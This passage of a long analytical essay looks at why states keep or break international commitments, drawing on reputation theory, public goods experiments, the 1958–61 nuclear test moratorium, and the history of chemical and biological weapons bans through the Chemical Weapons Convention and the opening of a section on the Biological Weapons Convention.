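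*Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, however, argues that rationalist scholars underestimate the reputational damage from a breach because they usually measure it by the treaties from which other states later exclude the violator. A breach may also lead other states to see the violator as a security threat, which could harm it far more than exclusion from a treaty. If so, reputation would give states a stronger reason to keep their security commitments than the standard measure implies, at least when others can see the breach.

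India's nuclear record is a rough check on these claims. Downs and Jones quote the legal scholar Richard Williamson, who wrote in 1995 that India had campaigned for a comprehensive test ban for decades and would face "severe costs" to its reputation if it didn't adhere to one. India stayed out of the treaty and tested weapons in 1998. The non-binding guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members export nuclear materials and technology, had kept India out of civilian nuclear trade for years. Yet the United States negotiated a nuclear cooperation deal with India in 2005 and 2006, and the group's forty-five members accepted the deal in September 2008.

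According to Guzman and Meyer, the United States had come to see India as a stable democracy and a possible market, and thought that leaving it outside the system weakened efforts against proliferation. India hadn't signed the relevant treaties, so this isn't a clean case of a broken promise, but it suggests that even a serious loss of standing can fade within a decade when powerful partners want to do business.

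### Why governments sometimes prefer a weaker promise

Governments often leave legal force out of their promises, which is odd if legal force puts more reputation at risk. Guzman and Meyer offer several explanations, including the ease of creating focal points. Their "loss avoidance" theory is based on the parties' joint loss from a violation.

When one company breaks a contract with another, a court can make it pay damages. The money goes to the injured company, so their combined wealth is unchanged. Penalties between states seldom transfer value this way. If Russia violated an arms agreement with the United States, its reputation would suffer around the world, but the United States wouldn't gain what Russia lost. Retaliation hurts both sides. A treaty therefore deters more violations than a pledge does, but each violation that still happens destroys more value than breaking a pledge would.

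Suppose two governments consider a hundred equally likely futures. In seventy, both would keep either a pledge or a treaty. In ten, only a treaty would prevent a violation, which would cost them 6 jointly. In the other twenty, one of them would violate either, and the heavier penalty for breaking a treaty would cost them an extra 4 jointly. The treaty saves 10 × 6 = 60 and adds losses of 20 × 4 = 80, so the pledge is better by 20 overall. If the last two groups of futures were reversed in size, the treaty would save 120 and add losses of only 40. (These numbers are invented, and for simplicity they ignore the smaller penalty for breaking a pledge.)

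On this account, governments choose pledges partly because they expect some violations that no available penalty would prevent. So even if governments violate pledges more often than treaties, that wouldn't prove the pledges were a mistake. But the theory assumes that governments try to maximise their joint gain. A pledge also suits a government that wants credit for a promise it doesn't intend to keep, and readers can't tell from the text of an agreement which motive lay behind it. Much of the harm from a violation may also fall on outsiders, and the parties have no reason to take that harm into account.

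A state can also revise soft law more easily than binding law by acting before others agree to the change. Guzman and Meyer call this the delegation theory, and their main example is the exception made for India. The United States made a nuclear deal with India that departed from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines before the group had changed them, then left the other members to decide whether to accept it. States may welcome this flexibility when they are unsure whether today's rule will suit them later, when formal renegotiation might fail, and when one state or a small group can set the new standard. But the lower penalties that make useful revision easier also encourage ordinary cheating.

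Their remaining explanation concerns international tribunals. A ruling usually binds only the states in the dispute, but it can change what all states expect a rule to require. States that want deeper cooperation can agree to a vague rule with reluctant partners, then set up a tribunal to make it more specific over time.

### Conditional cooperation

So far in this section, a party's reasons for keeping a promise have been about its own interests. Experiments suggest that many people will also give up money to cooperate if others cooperate too.

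Economists study this with public goods games. In a common version, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, including the one who contributed it. A player loses 0.6 by contributing a token, although the group gains 0.6. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32. A player who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything gets 44. Keeping all 20 tokens instead of contributing them gains a player 12 whatever the others do, so this is a many-party prisoner's dilemma with parallel payoff curves.

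In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) used a game that subjects played once, so nobody could earn a reputation or punish anyone in a later round. Each subject stated how much they would contribute at each possible level of contribution by the others, a variant of the strategy method. Half of the subjects were conditional cooperators, who gave more as others gave more. About a third were free riders, who gave nothing however much the others gave.

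*What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* reports that other researchers have replicated these findings. According to the paper, they surprised economists because some standard theories of altruism, and of the pleasure people take in giving, predict that a person in this kind of game will contribute the same amount whatever others do. Conditional cooperators, however, evidently care about what others give.

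For these people, wide compliance makes cooperation more attractive even though the financial gain from free-riding stays the same. People may therefore keep to a norm with visible support more than we would expect from the payoffs alone. But free riders don't respond to that support, and there may be enough of them to discourage the others from cooperating.

Cooperation also tends to decline when people play repeatedly. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute this to the many conditional cooperators who want to contribute, but somewhat less than others do. For example, if everyone starts by contributing 20 tokens and then gives 90 per cent of the previous round's average, contributions fall to about 7 tokens after ten rounds, even though nobody is a complete free rider. In their study, they classed 55 per cent of subjects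 as conditional cooperators and 23 per cent as free riders. Another 12 per cent were "triangle contributors", who give more as others do up to a point, and then less.

A norm can erode in a similar way when each company keeps its testing just below the industry average. But the experiments are better evidence about individuals than about companies or governments. An executive who is willing to match a colleague's contribution may not be free to match a rival's spending on safety, particularly if shareholders object.

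People can pledge more than they deliver. Dannenberg and Barrett (2016) tested this in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, using undergraduates at Magdeburg University in Germany. Each group chose a collective target for avoiding "dangerous" climate change. Players then made non-binding pledges before deciding how much to contribute. In some groups, players also reviewed one another, as governments do under the Paris climate agreement.

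In groups without a review, the average target was 84, the average pledge total was 74.7 and the average contribution was 58.1, or about 78 per cent of the pledges and 69 per cent of the target. Review was more likely to raise targets and pledges than contributions, and any increase in contributions was fairly small. Results varied widely between groups, so small differences between the averages mean little.

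This suggests that criticism alone may not close the gap between promises and conduct. If review raises pledges more than contributions, it can widen the gap. But a poor rating from fellow students is a mild penalty, and governments may care more about criticism from allies or voters. Pledges may also be more useful if none takes effect until everyone has approved the whole set, because conditional cooperators could then find out what others are offering without the risk of being the only ones to contribute.

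### Norms that parties stop questioning

In 1998, the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how states could come to follow a norm without calculating whether to comply. Campaigners, whom they called norm entrepreneurs, first persuade a critical mass of states to adopt it. The norm then spreads in a "cascade", as other governments join because they want legitimacy, esteem or the approval of their peers. Eventually officials internalise the norm, taking it for granted and hardly considering breaking it.

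Finnemore and Sikkink thought that the tipping point rarely came before about a third of states had adopted a norm. They also stressed that some states matter more than others, because a norm may not achieve its purpose without them. One of their examples was the ban on anti-personnel landmines, which about sixty governments supported by May 1997. More than 120 signed the treaty that December.

Besides making a violation more damaging to the violator, wide adoption of a norm may keep officials from even discussing violation as an option, much as the managerial school expects bureaucratic habit to do. A party that never weighs the gain from defecting won't notice when that gain increases. This is a common explanation for the long reluctance to use chemical weapons.

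But a government that joins a cascade to win approval may not have internalised the norm, and may keep the rule only while others are watching. The United States, Russia and China all stayed out of the landmine treaty, so a rapid cascade needn't include the states with most reason to use a weapon. An internalised norm is also hard to distinguish from one that nobody has had much reason to break. The best evidence would come from parties that kept a rule when breaking it would have been useful and safe, but researchers seldom have access to the discussions that would show whether officials rejected the idea or never thought of it.

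### Which non-binding rules states keep

Dinah Shelton, a law professor, led a three-year project that compared non-binding rules in human rights, the environment, arms control, and trade and finance. Her preliminary findings, reported by de Jonge Oudraat and Simmons (1999) in *Commitment and Compliance*, were that compliance tended to be better when more states agreed that a problem needed attention. This gives some support to the idea that breadth helps. Compliance was also better when obligations were specific, when someone monitored them, and when states could respond to a breach by withholding their own compliance. Rules that prohibited an action worked better than rules that required one.

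United Nations resolutions on driftnet fishing set clear obligations, and states complied well. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is much vaguer, and compliance with it was relatively low. Environmental norms among Asian and Pacific economies failed because no member took the lead and there was little follow-up. Compliance also changed over time, declining under the Helsinki accords and improving under human rights agreements in the Americas.

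The project examined fifteen cases and proposed about as many factors that might affect compliance, so it can't establish how much each factor mattered. Most of the non-binding rules also supplemented binding ones. In arms control, states often used them to reaffirm a treaty and press states that hadn't ratified or complied with it. The binding rules may therefore explain some of the success in these cases. The pause in nuclear testing between 1958 and 1961 is a better test, because the states involved had no treaty on testing.

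### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958, as they began talks on a test ban in Geneva. They hadn't signed a treaty, and each government was responsible for its own pause. The arrangement was promising on most of Shelton's criteria. The rule was fairly clear and required states only to refrain from something. The few parties could each answer a breach in kind and detect large explosions in the atmosphere from a distance.

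The pause lasted almost three years, though the commitment behind it weakened. In December 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States would consider itself free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet government said it would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had not joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September. Dozens more tests followed that autumn, including one of about 50 megatons on 30 October, the largest human-made explosion ever.

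The Soviet Union announced its decision before the first of these tests and didn't hide them. Judged by its explosions alone, it openly withdrew from a commitment that the United States had already loosened. But a government can't organise a series of that size in two days, so the Soviet Union must have been preparing while it still benefited from American and British restraint. The moratorium covered only explosions, so a government could design new weapons and get a test site ready while still complying, right up to the day it chose to resume testing.

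Monitoring therefore detected a breach well but was much less useful for preventing one. The United States began testing underground again on 15 September but didn't resume atmospheric testing until April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union. Secret preparation delays the response even if everyone notices the breach at once, just as slow detection does in the repeated game. The advantage of preparing secretly may also grow the longer a pause lasts, if the side that intends to keep the pause lets its test sites run down.

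The episode is harder to interpret as a test of reputation. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that the United States would never again offer an uninspected moratorium, citing the secret preparations. Yet in August 1963 the same three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Soviet conduct had damaged trust in one kind of promise but had not ruled out other agreements with the Soviet Union, much as Downs and Jones would expect. The treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to distinguish from earthquakes.

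A longer notice period might have made the moratorium safer. The United States had two days' notice, which left it no time to catch up. Six months would have let it prepare its own tests before the Soviet series began. But a promise to give six months' notice would also have been unenforceable, and a government that had finished preparing to test would have had a strong reason to break it.

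## Chemical weapons: a ban on use that was mostly kept

The ban on using poison gas in war has a much longer record than the pause in nuclear testing. Its main treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, had 147 parties by June 2025 but has never had inspections or fixed penalties. Although the Protocol is legally binding, some of the major powers in the Second World War hadn't ratified it, and for them the ban was close to a non-binding norm.

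### What the early bans left open

At the 1899 peace conference in The Hague, a group of states promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. No such weapon existed yet. According to *Norms and Deterrence* (Price and Tannenwald), the delegates accepted the promise largely because they didn't expect it to matter. The United States refused to sign. Its naval delegate thought gas might prove decisive in a future war without causing needless suffering (Zanders 2025, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*). Britain then refused too, because support was no longer unanimous.

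The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* had two large gaps. It covered only projectiles, and near Ypres in April 1915 German troops instead released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it to the Allied trenches. It also applied only in wars between its parties, and once a single non-party joined the fighting, it no longer bound the parties even toward each other.

The next attempt came at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22. A subcommittee of experts advised treating gas like any other weapon and banning its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban instead. The treaty never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines, but its wording on gas became the basis for the Geneva Protocol. Price and Tannenwald think the promoters of gas warfare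 unintentionally helped bring about the ban. Chemical companies and gas-warfare departments had exaggerated the danger to win tariffs and budgets, which frightened the public and led to new efforts to outlaw gas.

The negotiators in Geneva had met to regulate the arms trade, and first considered restricting trade in chemical weapons. They couldn't separate that trade from ordinary commerce, because industry used the same chemicals. Zanders adds that smaller states worried a trade ban would leave them unable to buy gas to retaliate with, while countries with large chemical industries could make as much as they liked. The conference therefore banned only the use of gas and left states free to develop, produce and stockpile it.

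Even the ban on use had conditions. The parties to the *Geneva Protocol* (1925) agreed to be bound "as between themselves". Zanders reads this as a contract under which a party may answer a gas attack with gas and owes nothing to non-parties, colonies or insurgents. Many governments made these limits explicit in reservations when they joined. *Geneva Protocol*, a guide by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, concludes that the treaty became in effect an agreement not to use such weapons first. The guide lists 23 states that still hold reservations, including China, Syria and the United States.

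The reservations enforced the ban much as the grim trigger enforces cooperation in a repeated game. But a government can threaten to reply with gas only if it has some, so such enforcement gives every member a reason to keep the banned weapon. Wider membership didn't remove that reason, since production was legal and nobody checked who was preparing to cheat. The Soviet Union, for example, read the Protocol as a no-first-use treaty and went on developing chemical and biological weapons, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

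### Three explanations for the absence of gas

The main European powers prepared for gas warfare before and during the Second World War, and Britain issued gas masks to its civilians. Germany used gas to murder prisoners on a vast scale in its camps. Yet armies made little use of gas on the battlefields of Europe during the war.

Fear of retaliation is the simplest explanation. If it is right, a state will hold back when its enemy can answer in kind, and will use gas when gas would help and the enemy can't. This fits the war in Europe well. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its officials suspected that the Allies had them too. Deterrence depends on what a government believes its enemy can do, so this mistaken belief was enough to deter Germany.

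Price and Tannenwald reply that this doesn't explain what was special about gas. They ask why governments would fear retaliation with gas more than retaliation with incendiary bombs. Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities even though each could retaliate in kind.

In *Which norms matter?*, Legro (1997) compares gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians, which governments had also tried to restrict between the wars. Germany accepted rules protecting merchant crews in 1936 but abandoned them within months of the outbreak of war. Legro argues that whether a restriction held depended more on an armed service's organisational culture, meaning its settled ideas about how to fight, than on the strength of the international rule. Many officers disliked gas because it contaminated ground their own troops had to cross and added to the supplies they had to carry.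 If Legro is right, an army with this outlook will not use gas even against a defenceless enemy, and an army that has built gas into its plans may use it despite a treaty.

The third explanation, developed mainly by the political scientist Richard Price, is a taboo. Governments and the public come to regard gas as a weapon that respectable states don't use, so officials hold back even when using it would be useful and safe. If this explanation is right, violators will deny or excuse what they did instead of defending gas as an ordinary weapon.

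Price and Tannenwald note that historians usually give three reasons for restraint in the Second World War: warnings of retaliation, revulsion backed by law and public opinion, and armies that weren't ready to use gas. They argue that the ban was part of the reason armies weren't ready, since legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. If they are right, the norm helped to produce the doctrine that Legro emphasises.

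The ban may also have made retaliation a better deterrent. Schelling argued elsewhere that enemies who can't negotiate can both recognise "no gas" as a limit, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. Bombing had no such obvious limit, because armies were already bombing military targets near towns. If he was right, the ban worked as a focal point, and could have done so even if nobody felt revulsion at gas.

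### Victims who could not answer in kind

The explanations are easier to tell apart when only one side could use gas effectively.

| Possible user and opponent | Could the opponent answer in kind? | Had the possible user ratified the Protocol? | Did it use gas in battle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany against Britain, 1939–45 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Japan against China, 1937–45 | Hardly | No | Yes |
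| United States against Japan, 1941–45 | Hardly, by the end | No | No |

Italian aircraft attacked Ethiopian soldiers and civilians with mustard gas, although both countries were parties to the Protocol. Most Ethiopian soldiers carried traditional weapons, especially spears, according to SIPRI's *Italo-Ethiopian war*. The League of Nations had already imposed economic sanctions on Italy for the invasion, but they did not cover oil. Emperor Haile Selassie described the gas attacks in a speech to the League on 30 June 1936 (reprinted by BlackPast) and asked what its members intended to do. They lifted the sanctions the following month.

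The retaliation theory predicts Italy's conduct. A taboo that applied everywhere would not explain it, but Price and Tannenwald describe a narrower one, which restrained "civilised" states mainly in wars against each other. Italy argued that Ethiopia had shown itself unworthy of being counted as civilised. The treaties offer some support for the narrower taboo, since the Hague declaration had protected only the states that joined it. But it is hard to test against the retaliation theory, because the peoples whom European governments called uncivilised usually also lacked chemical weapons, so both theories predict the same victims.

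Japan used gas against Chinese forces many times from the late 1930s, including tear gas, vomiting agents and mustard gas. China had little ability to retaliate. In June 1942 President Roosevelt warned that if Japan continued, the United States would treat the attacks as attacks on Americans and retaliate. Japan almost never used gas against American troops. The retaliation theory best explains this difference, because the Japanese army had the same doctrine and legal position against both enemies. Legro's theory can explain why the army was ready to use gas, but not so easily why it used almost none against the Americans.

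American conduct towards Japan is better evidence for a taboo. Price and Tannenwald argue that gas would have been enormously effective against Japanese soldiers in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, and that the United States faced no threat of retaliation there. The United States still didn't use gas, even though it had no duty under the Protocol, which the Senate approved only in the 1970s. Roosevelt had nevertheless declared in 1943 that the country would not use such weapons unless its enemies did so first.

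This case calls for caution, first because the United States spent only about three months in a position where gas was both useful and fairly safe. Until Germany surrendered in May 1945, American planners had to consider that a gas war in the Pacific might spread to Europe, and Japan could still have retaliated against China. The war ended in August. Second, later in May General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, discussed using gas against Japanese soldiers who held out in strong positions.

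Price and Tannenwald also list later wars in which an army faced no threat of gas but apparently didn't use any, including Korea, Algeria, Vietnam and Afghanistan. Some of these cases now look weaker. The historian Christophe Lafaye has documented that special French units used toxic gas against fighters hiding in Algerian caves. In Vietnam, the United States sprayed Agent Orange and other herbicides for about a decade. The United States Institute of Peace notes that neither the United States nor South Vietnam was then a party to the Protocol, and that Washington dismissed accusations of chemical warfare as propaganda. Herbicides and tear gas differ from mustard gas, but their use shows that governments could employ chemicals near the limits of the ban by disputing what it covered.

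The threat of retaliation seems to have mattered most in determining which countries were attacked with chemical weapons. It doesn't fully explain why the United States held back in 1945, or why many later wars were fought without mustard gas or nerve agents. The taboo and military habit probably both contributed in those cases. Legal obligation was a poor predictor of restraint, since Italy broke a treaty it had ratified and the United States followed a rule it hadn't accepted as law.

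### Iraq's use of gas and the weak response

Iraq began using mustard gas against Iran in 1983 and later added nerve agents. Both countries were parties to the Protocol. In 1984, United Nations experts confirmed that chemical weapons had been used, but the Security Council didn't name Iraq as the user until 1986 and never imposed sanctions for the attacks. Several powerful governments preferred an Iraqi victory to an Iranian one. In March 1988, a chemical attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja killed thousands of civilians.

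Until the last year of the war, Iraq denied using gas. It then said it supported the general prohibition but had a right to defend its territory. In July 1988 its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told reporters that they lived on "a civilized continent" and that there were different views on the matter.

In *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, Price wrote that a norm can remain valid when a state violates it, depending on how the violator justifies itself and how others respond. Iraq's excuses fit the idea of a strong taboo, since it did not try to present gas as a normal weapon. But the response of other governments, which Price called tepid, does not fit that idea. Price thought it followed an older pattern of tolerating the use of gas outside the industrialised world.

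Treating denial as evidence of a strong taboo is risky, because if both restraint and denied violations support the claim that a taboo exists, little could count against that claim. Iraq's denials suggest that it expected some harm from admitting it had used gas, but they don't show that this concern affected its decision to use it, and for five years it evidently didn't.

Impunity seems to have changed some incentives. Iraq used gas against Iran more effectively as the war went on, and attacked Kurdish villages with it again after the ceasefire in August 1988. In October 1988 Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, then speaker of Iran's parliament, said the war had shown that chemical weapons could be decisive and that the world's moral teachings counted for little in a serious war. Iran later acknowledged that it had developed a chemical weapons capability. In terms of the assurance game, Iran was preparing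 to abandon restraint because it no longer expected restraint from others.

However, Iraq still had chemical weapons when it fought an American-led coalition in 1991, and it didn't use them against coalition troops. The United States had threatened severe retaliation, and several coalition members had nuclear weapons. Iraq had apparently learned only that it could gas opponents with few powerful friends, not that the ban no longer mattered.

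Governments also responded to the war by trying to strengthen the ban. NTI links the January 1989 Paris conference, which reaffirmed the Protocol, to Iraq's use of gas and to the growing number of states able to make chemical weapons. Negotiators finished a much stronger treaty less than four years later. The failure to punish Iraq made gas more attractive to some states in the short run, but it also helped persuade others that a ban on use alone was no longer enough.

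It is harder to say whether Iraq's impunity in the 1980s encouraged Syria to use gas three decades later. Syria had built its chemical arsenal mainly as a counterweight to Israel, and its government was fighting for survival in a civil war. It might have used gas even if other countries had punished Iraq.

### What the Chemical Weapons Convention added

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. In a book chapter also called *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, Zanders contrasts the Convention's promise "never under any circumstances" to do these things with the Protocol, which was a contract between its parties. Each party to the Convention makes the promise separately, so one state's breach no longer frees the others to retaliate with gas.

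This solved a problem the Protocol had created, because parties no longer needed stockpiles to enforce the rule and weren't allowed to have them. But a state that secretly kept some gas would no longer face retaliation in kind, so the Convention had to make secret stockpiles easier to find or give states more reason not to keep them.

As its first safeguard, the Convention requires parties to declare any chemical weapons and the plants that made them, as well as civilian facilities that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Convention, then routinely visit declared sites and verify that weapons are gone. For undeclared sites, any party can request a "challenge inspection" at short notice anywhere on another party's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council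 can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to.

The Convention also gave states a commercial reason to join. Its parties may not trade certain chemicals with non-parties (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, *Compliance and Enforcement*, 2019), so each new member leaves the remaining outsiders with fewer suppliers and customers. This counteracts Schelling's problem of the reluctant last holdouts. By 2025 the Convention had 193 parties. Egypt and North Korea were among the few states that hadn't joined, and Israel had signed but not ratified.

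Eight states declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. The original deadline for destroying them was 2007, and the latest extension the treaty allowed ended in 2012. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last declared stocks in the world in July 2023. Other parties largely tolerated these delays. The work was expensive and dangerous, and inspectors could see it progressing, so the delays didn't suggest that either country wanted to keep its weapons. The managerial school expects this sort of noncompliance.

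The success also fits the view of Downs and colleagues that demanding agreements need strong enforcement, since the Convention required far more than the Protocol and provided far more verification. But the two largest possessors had agreed to cut their stocks before the Convention existed. By then much of their gas was old and hazardous to store, so they were less keen to keep it than the tonnage suggests.

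Challenge inspections, by contrast, went unused for at least the Convention's first 25 years. A government that asks for one may have to reveal what its spies know, and will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The accused state may also demand an inspection in return. The accusing state takes most of these risks, though all the other parties would gain from catching a cheat. Downs's point about punishment in large agreements therefore also applies to detection.

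### Violations since the Convention

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under pressure. In August of that year, a sarin attack on the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria then accepted a US-Russian plan for its chemical disarmament and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International teams had removed them all from the country by the summer of 2014. Price saw the response to the attack as a significant change from the world's indifference to Iraq's attacks.

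The declaration turned out to be incomplete. OPCW experts raised 26 issues about it over the following decade, and 19 were still unresolved when President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. OPCW investigators also found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had used sarin in March 2017 and chlorine at Douma in April 2018, where 43 people died. In 2025, with a new Syrian government offering to cooperate, the OPCW said that more than a hundred sites might have been connected to the old programme.

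Syria therefore covertly violated a treaty that had inspectors, as the Soviet Union had covertly violated the biological weapons treaty, which had none. Inspection still made a large difference, because Syria no longer had the chemicals it had declared, which were enough to kill a great many people. But inspection couldn't prove that Syria had nothing else. Syria also relied more on chlorine, which any state may own for purposes such as treating water. An attacker using chlorine needs no illegal stockpile, and investigators have to prove how it got to the scene.

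The penalties came slowly and mostly from outside the Convention. The United States attacked Syrian targets in 2017, and again with Britain and France in 2018. The Convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, four years after the sarin attacks that prompted the decision. Confirmed chemical attacks became rare after 2018, but by then the Syrian government was winning the war, so the air strikes may not have been the reason.

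Russia's violation involved very small quantities. *Chemical Weapons and the Hierarchy of Victims* (Horschig and Tezcür, 2021) describes the attempt by Russian assassins in March 2018 to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military officer who had spied for Britain, with the nerve agent Novichok. He and his daughter survived, but a British woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that summer after contact with a discarded bottle of the poison. The OPCW had certified the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile less than six months before the attack. In 2020 German laboratories found a Novichok agent in samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and the OPCW confirmed that he had been exposed to one. Russia denied responsibility for both poisonings.

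A few grams of poison are almost impossible to find by inspecting factories, and they have none of the battlefield value that worried the Convention's drafters. The parties responded in 2019 by adding Novichok agents to the Convention's lists of controlled chemicals. Western governments expelled more than a hundred Russian diplomats after the Skripal attack, but the poisoning of Navalny two years later suggests that the expulsions weren't a strong deterrent.

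The war in Ukraine has brought chemicals back to a European battlefield. The OPCW reported in November 2024, February 2025 and June 2025 that samples from the front line contained CS, a common tear gas. Police may use CS, but the Convention forbids it as a method of warfare, partly because an army that can't identify a gas may assume it is a deadlier one and escalate. The OPCW didn't say who had used it. The United States had accused Russia in May 2024 of using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Dutch and German intelligence services said in July 2025 that such attacks had become widespread. Russia denies this and accuses Ukraine of similar violations.

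Russia lost some standing in November 2023, when it failed to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council. But it was already under heavy sanctions for invading Ukraine, so other governments had few further penalties to threaten. A rule is harder to enforce against a state that no longer cooperates much with the governments that would punish it, much as Downs and Jones would expect.

### Use, stockpiles and the wish to conceal

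Wide acceptance of the ban probably reduced the use of gas, though mainly where something else supported the ban. Most wars since 1918 have had no large gas attacks, including wars in which one side could have used gas safely. The worst violations happened where the victims couldn't retaliate and outsiders had reasons to ignore the attacks. In terms of the ten-company formula, nearly every state complied, but the penalty each would impose for a violation depended on the victim, and Italy and Iraq could expect it to be small.

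Joining the Protocol did little to reduce stockpiles. The two superpowers built up tens of thousands of tonnes of gas during the Cold War, and the Soviet Union was a party to the Protocol throughout. A ban may even suggest that a weapon is worth having, as the Japanese army doctor Shiro Ishii concluded about germ warfare. Stockpiles fell once the superpowers no longer wanted them and a later treaty let each side check that the other was destroying its own.

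The change in how violators behave is easier to see. In 1915 Germany openly defended gas as no more cruel than blowing soldiers apart with artillery. In the 1920s the American senator David Reed opposed the Protocol, arguing that gas was more humane than bayonets and shrapnel. Iraq made no such argument in the 1980s, and neither Syria nor Russia has made it since. In an interview for BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Price suggested that Iraq's refusal to admit using gas had "in a curious way" reinforced the idea that using it is aberrant.

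A government that wants to deny a chemical attack may choose chlorine over sarin, or tear gas over mustard gas, and has to avoid attacks so large that nobody would believe the denial. These choices make gas less useful in war and some potential victims safer. But they also make violations harder to prove and easier for other governments to ignore. The OPCW took almost five years to publish its finding that the Syrian air force had carried out the attack on Douma.

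## Biological weapons: secret programmes behind a widely accepted ban

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, was the first treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons, but it has never had inspectors or an equivalent of the OPCW. Its four-person Implementation Support Unit in Geneva arranges meetings and collects reports. The unit's background paper, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ...* (2025), lists 189 parties, while SIPRI counts 190.

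A government that wanted to cheat might welcome such a treaty. As more states give up biological weapons, fewer can retaliate with them. Armies and hospitals that no longer expect an attack may stop preparing for one. Accusations of cheating become harder to believe when nearly every state has renounced the weapons, and some governments may take the ban itself as a sign that they work.

In the ten-company formula, disarmed and unprepared rivals would increase *r*, the advantage a cheater gains from each party that complies. Lower suspicion would reduce *p*, the chance of getting caught. If the ban drew attention to the weapon, cheating would look more valuable regardless of how many others complied. The evidence for these three effects is uneven, and it is weakest for the third, which has the most memorable story behind it.

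### Ishii and the idea that a ban advertises a weapon

Shiro Ishii, a Japanese army doctor, led Unit 731, a secret unit in occupied Manchuria that developed germ weapons and killed prisoners in experiments. He is supposed to have concluded from the Geneva Protocol's ban on germ weapons that they were effective, since governments would not bother to ban a weapon that didn't work.

The evidence for this is thin. In *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, Tsuneishi (2005) writes only that "it is said" that the signing of the Protocol in 1925 first convinced Ishii of the need for biological weapons. Tsuneishi is a leading specialist on the unit and cites documents for other points, but he gives no source for this one and doesn't explain Ishii's reasoning. The story may be true, but it is hearsay, and Ishii had other reasons to be interested. He spent two years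 studying research centres in Europe and America before the army set up a laboratory for him in 1932.

If Ishii did conclude that the weapon must work, he was largely wrong. In October 1940, Japanese bombers dropped plague-infected fleas on the Chinese city of Ningbo from only 200 metres. The epidemic killed 106 people, and Tsuneishi considers the attack a military failure given the risk to the aircraft. A few months later, Ishii told a superior that spreading disease deliberately was harder than he had once thought. In 1942, Japanese troops in Zhejiang province overran an area that their own side had contaminated. More than 10,000 of them fell ill, and over 1,700 died.

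It is also doubtful that a ban makes a weapon look more worth having as more states accept it. States give up useless weapons more readily than useful ones, so near-universal acceptance could equally suggest that the weapon isn't worth having.

Other countries' weapons programmes probably did more than the treaty to draw attention to biological weapons. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, testimony to the US Congress, says that Soviet scientists learned from captured Japanese information and from books by Theodor Rosebury, a leading figure in the American wartime programme. He adds that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 could already be seen in the earlier American work.

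### The American renunciation and the treaty text

President Nixon ended the American offensive programme on 25 November 1969, before any treaty required it. Cross and Klotz, in *Perspectives on the Biological Weapons Convention*, trace the decision partly to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist. On a visit to the army's germ-weapons centre at Fort Detrick in 1960, Meselson asked why the country made anthrax, and his guide replied that it was a lot cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was a reason to stop, because the United States already had nuclear weapons and had nothing to gain by showing poorer countries a cheap way to kill on the same scale. His arguments later reached Nixon through Henry Kissinger.

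On this reasoning, the United States lost little by disarming first, whatever other countries did. It destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972.

Britain had also ended its programme, and proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union wanted the treaty to cover chemical weapons too, but changed its position in 1971 and worked out the final text with the United States. According to Leitenberg, the two countries dropped two important parts of the British draft, a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification. Cross and Klotz say that American officials thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept inspections. James Leonard, the chief American negotiator, called the result a "gentleman's agreement".

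Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins unless they can justify the types and amounts by peaceful purposes, such as protection against disease. They also promise not to make weapons for delivering them. Whether a flask of anthrax is legal may therefore depend on whether it is kept for vaccine work or for weapons.

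A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union was a permanent member, so it could veto any investigation of itself. The only complaint so far came from Russia in 2022 and relied on debunked claims about laboratories in Ukraine.

### The Soviet programme

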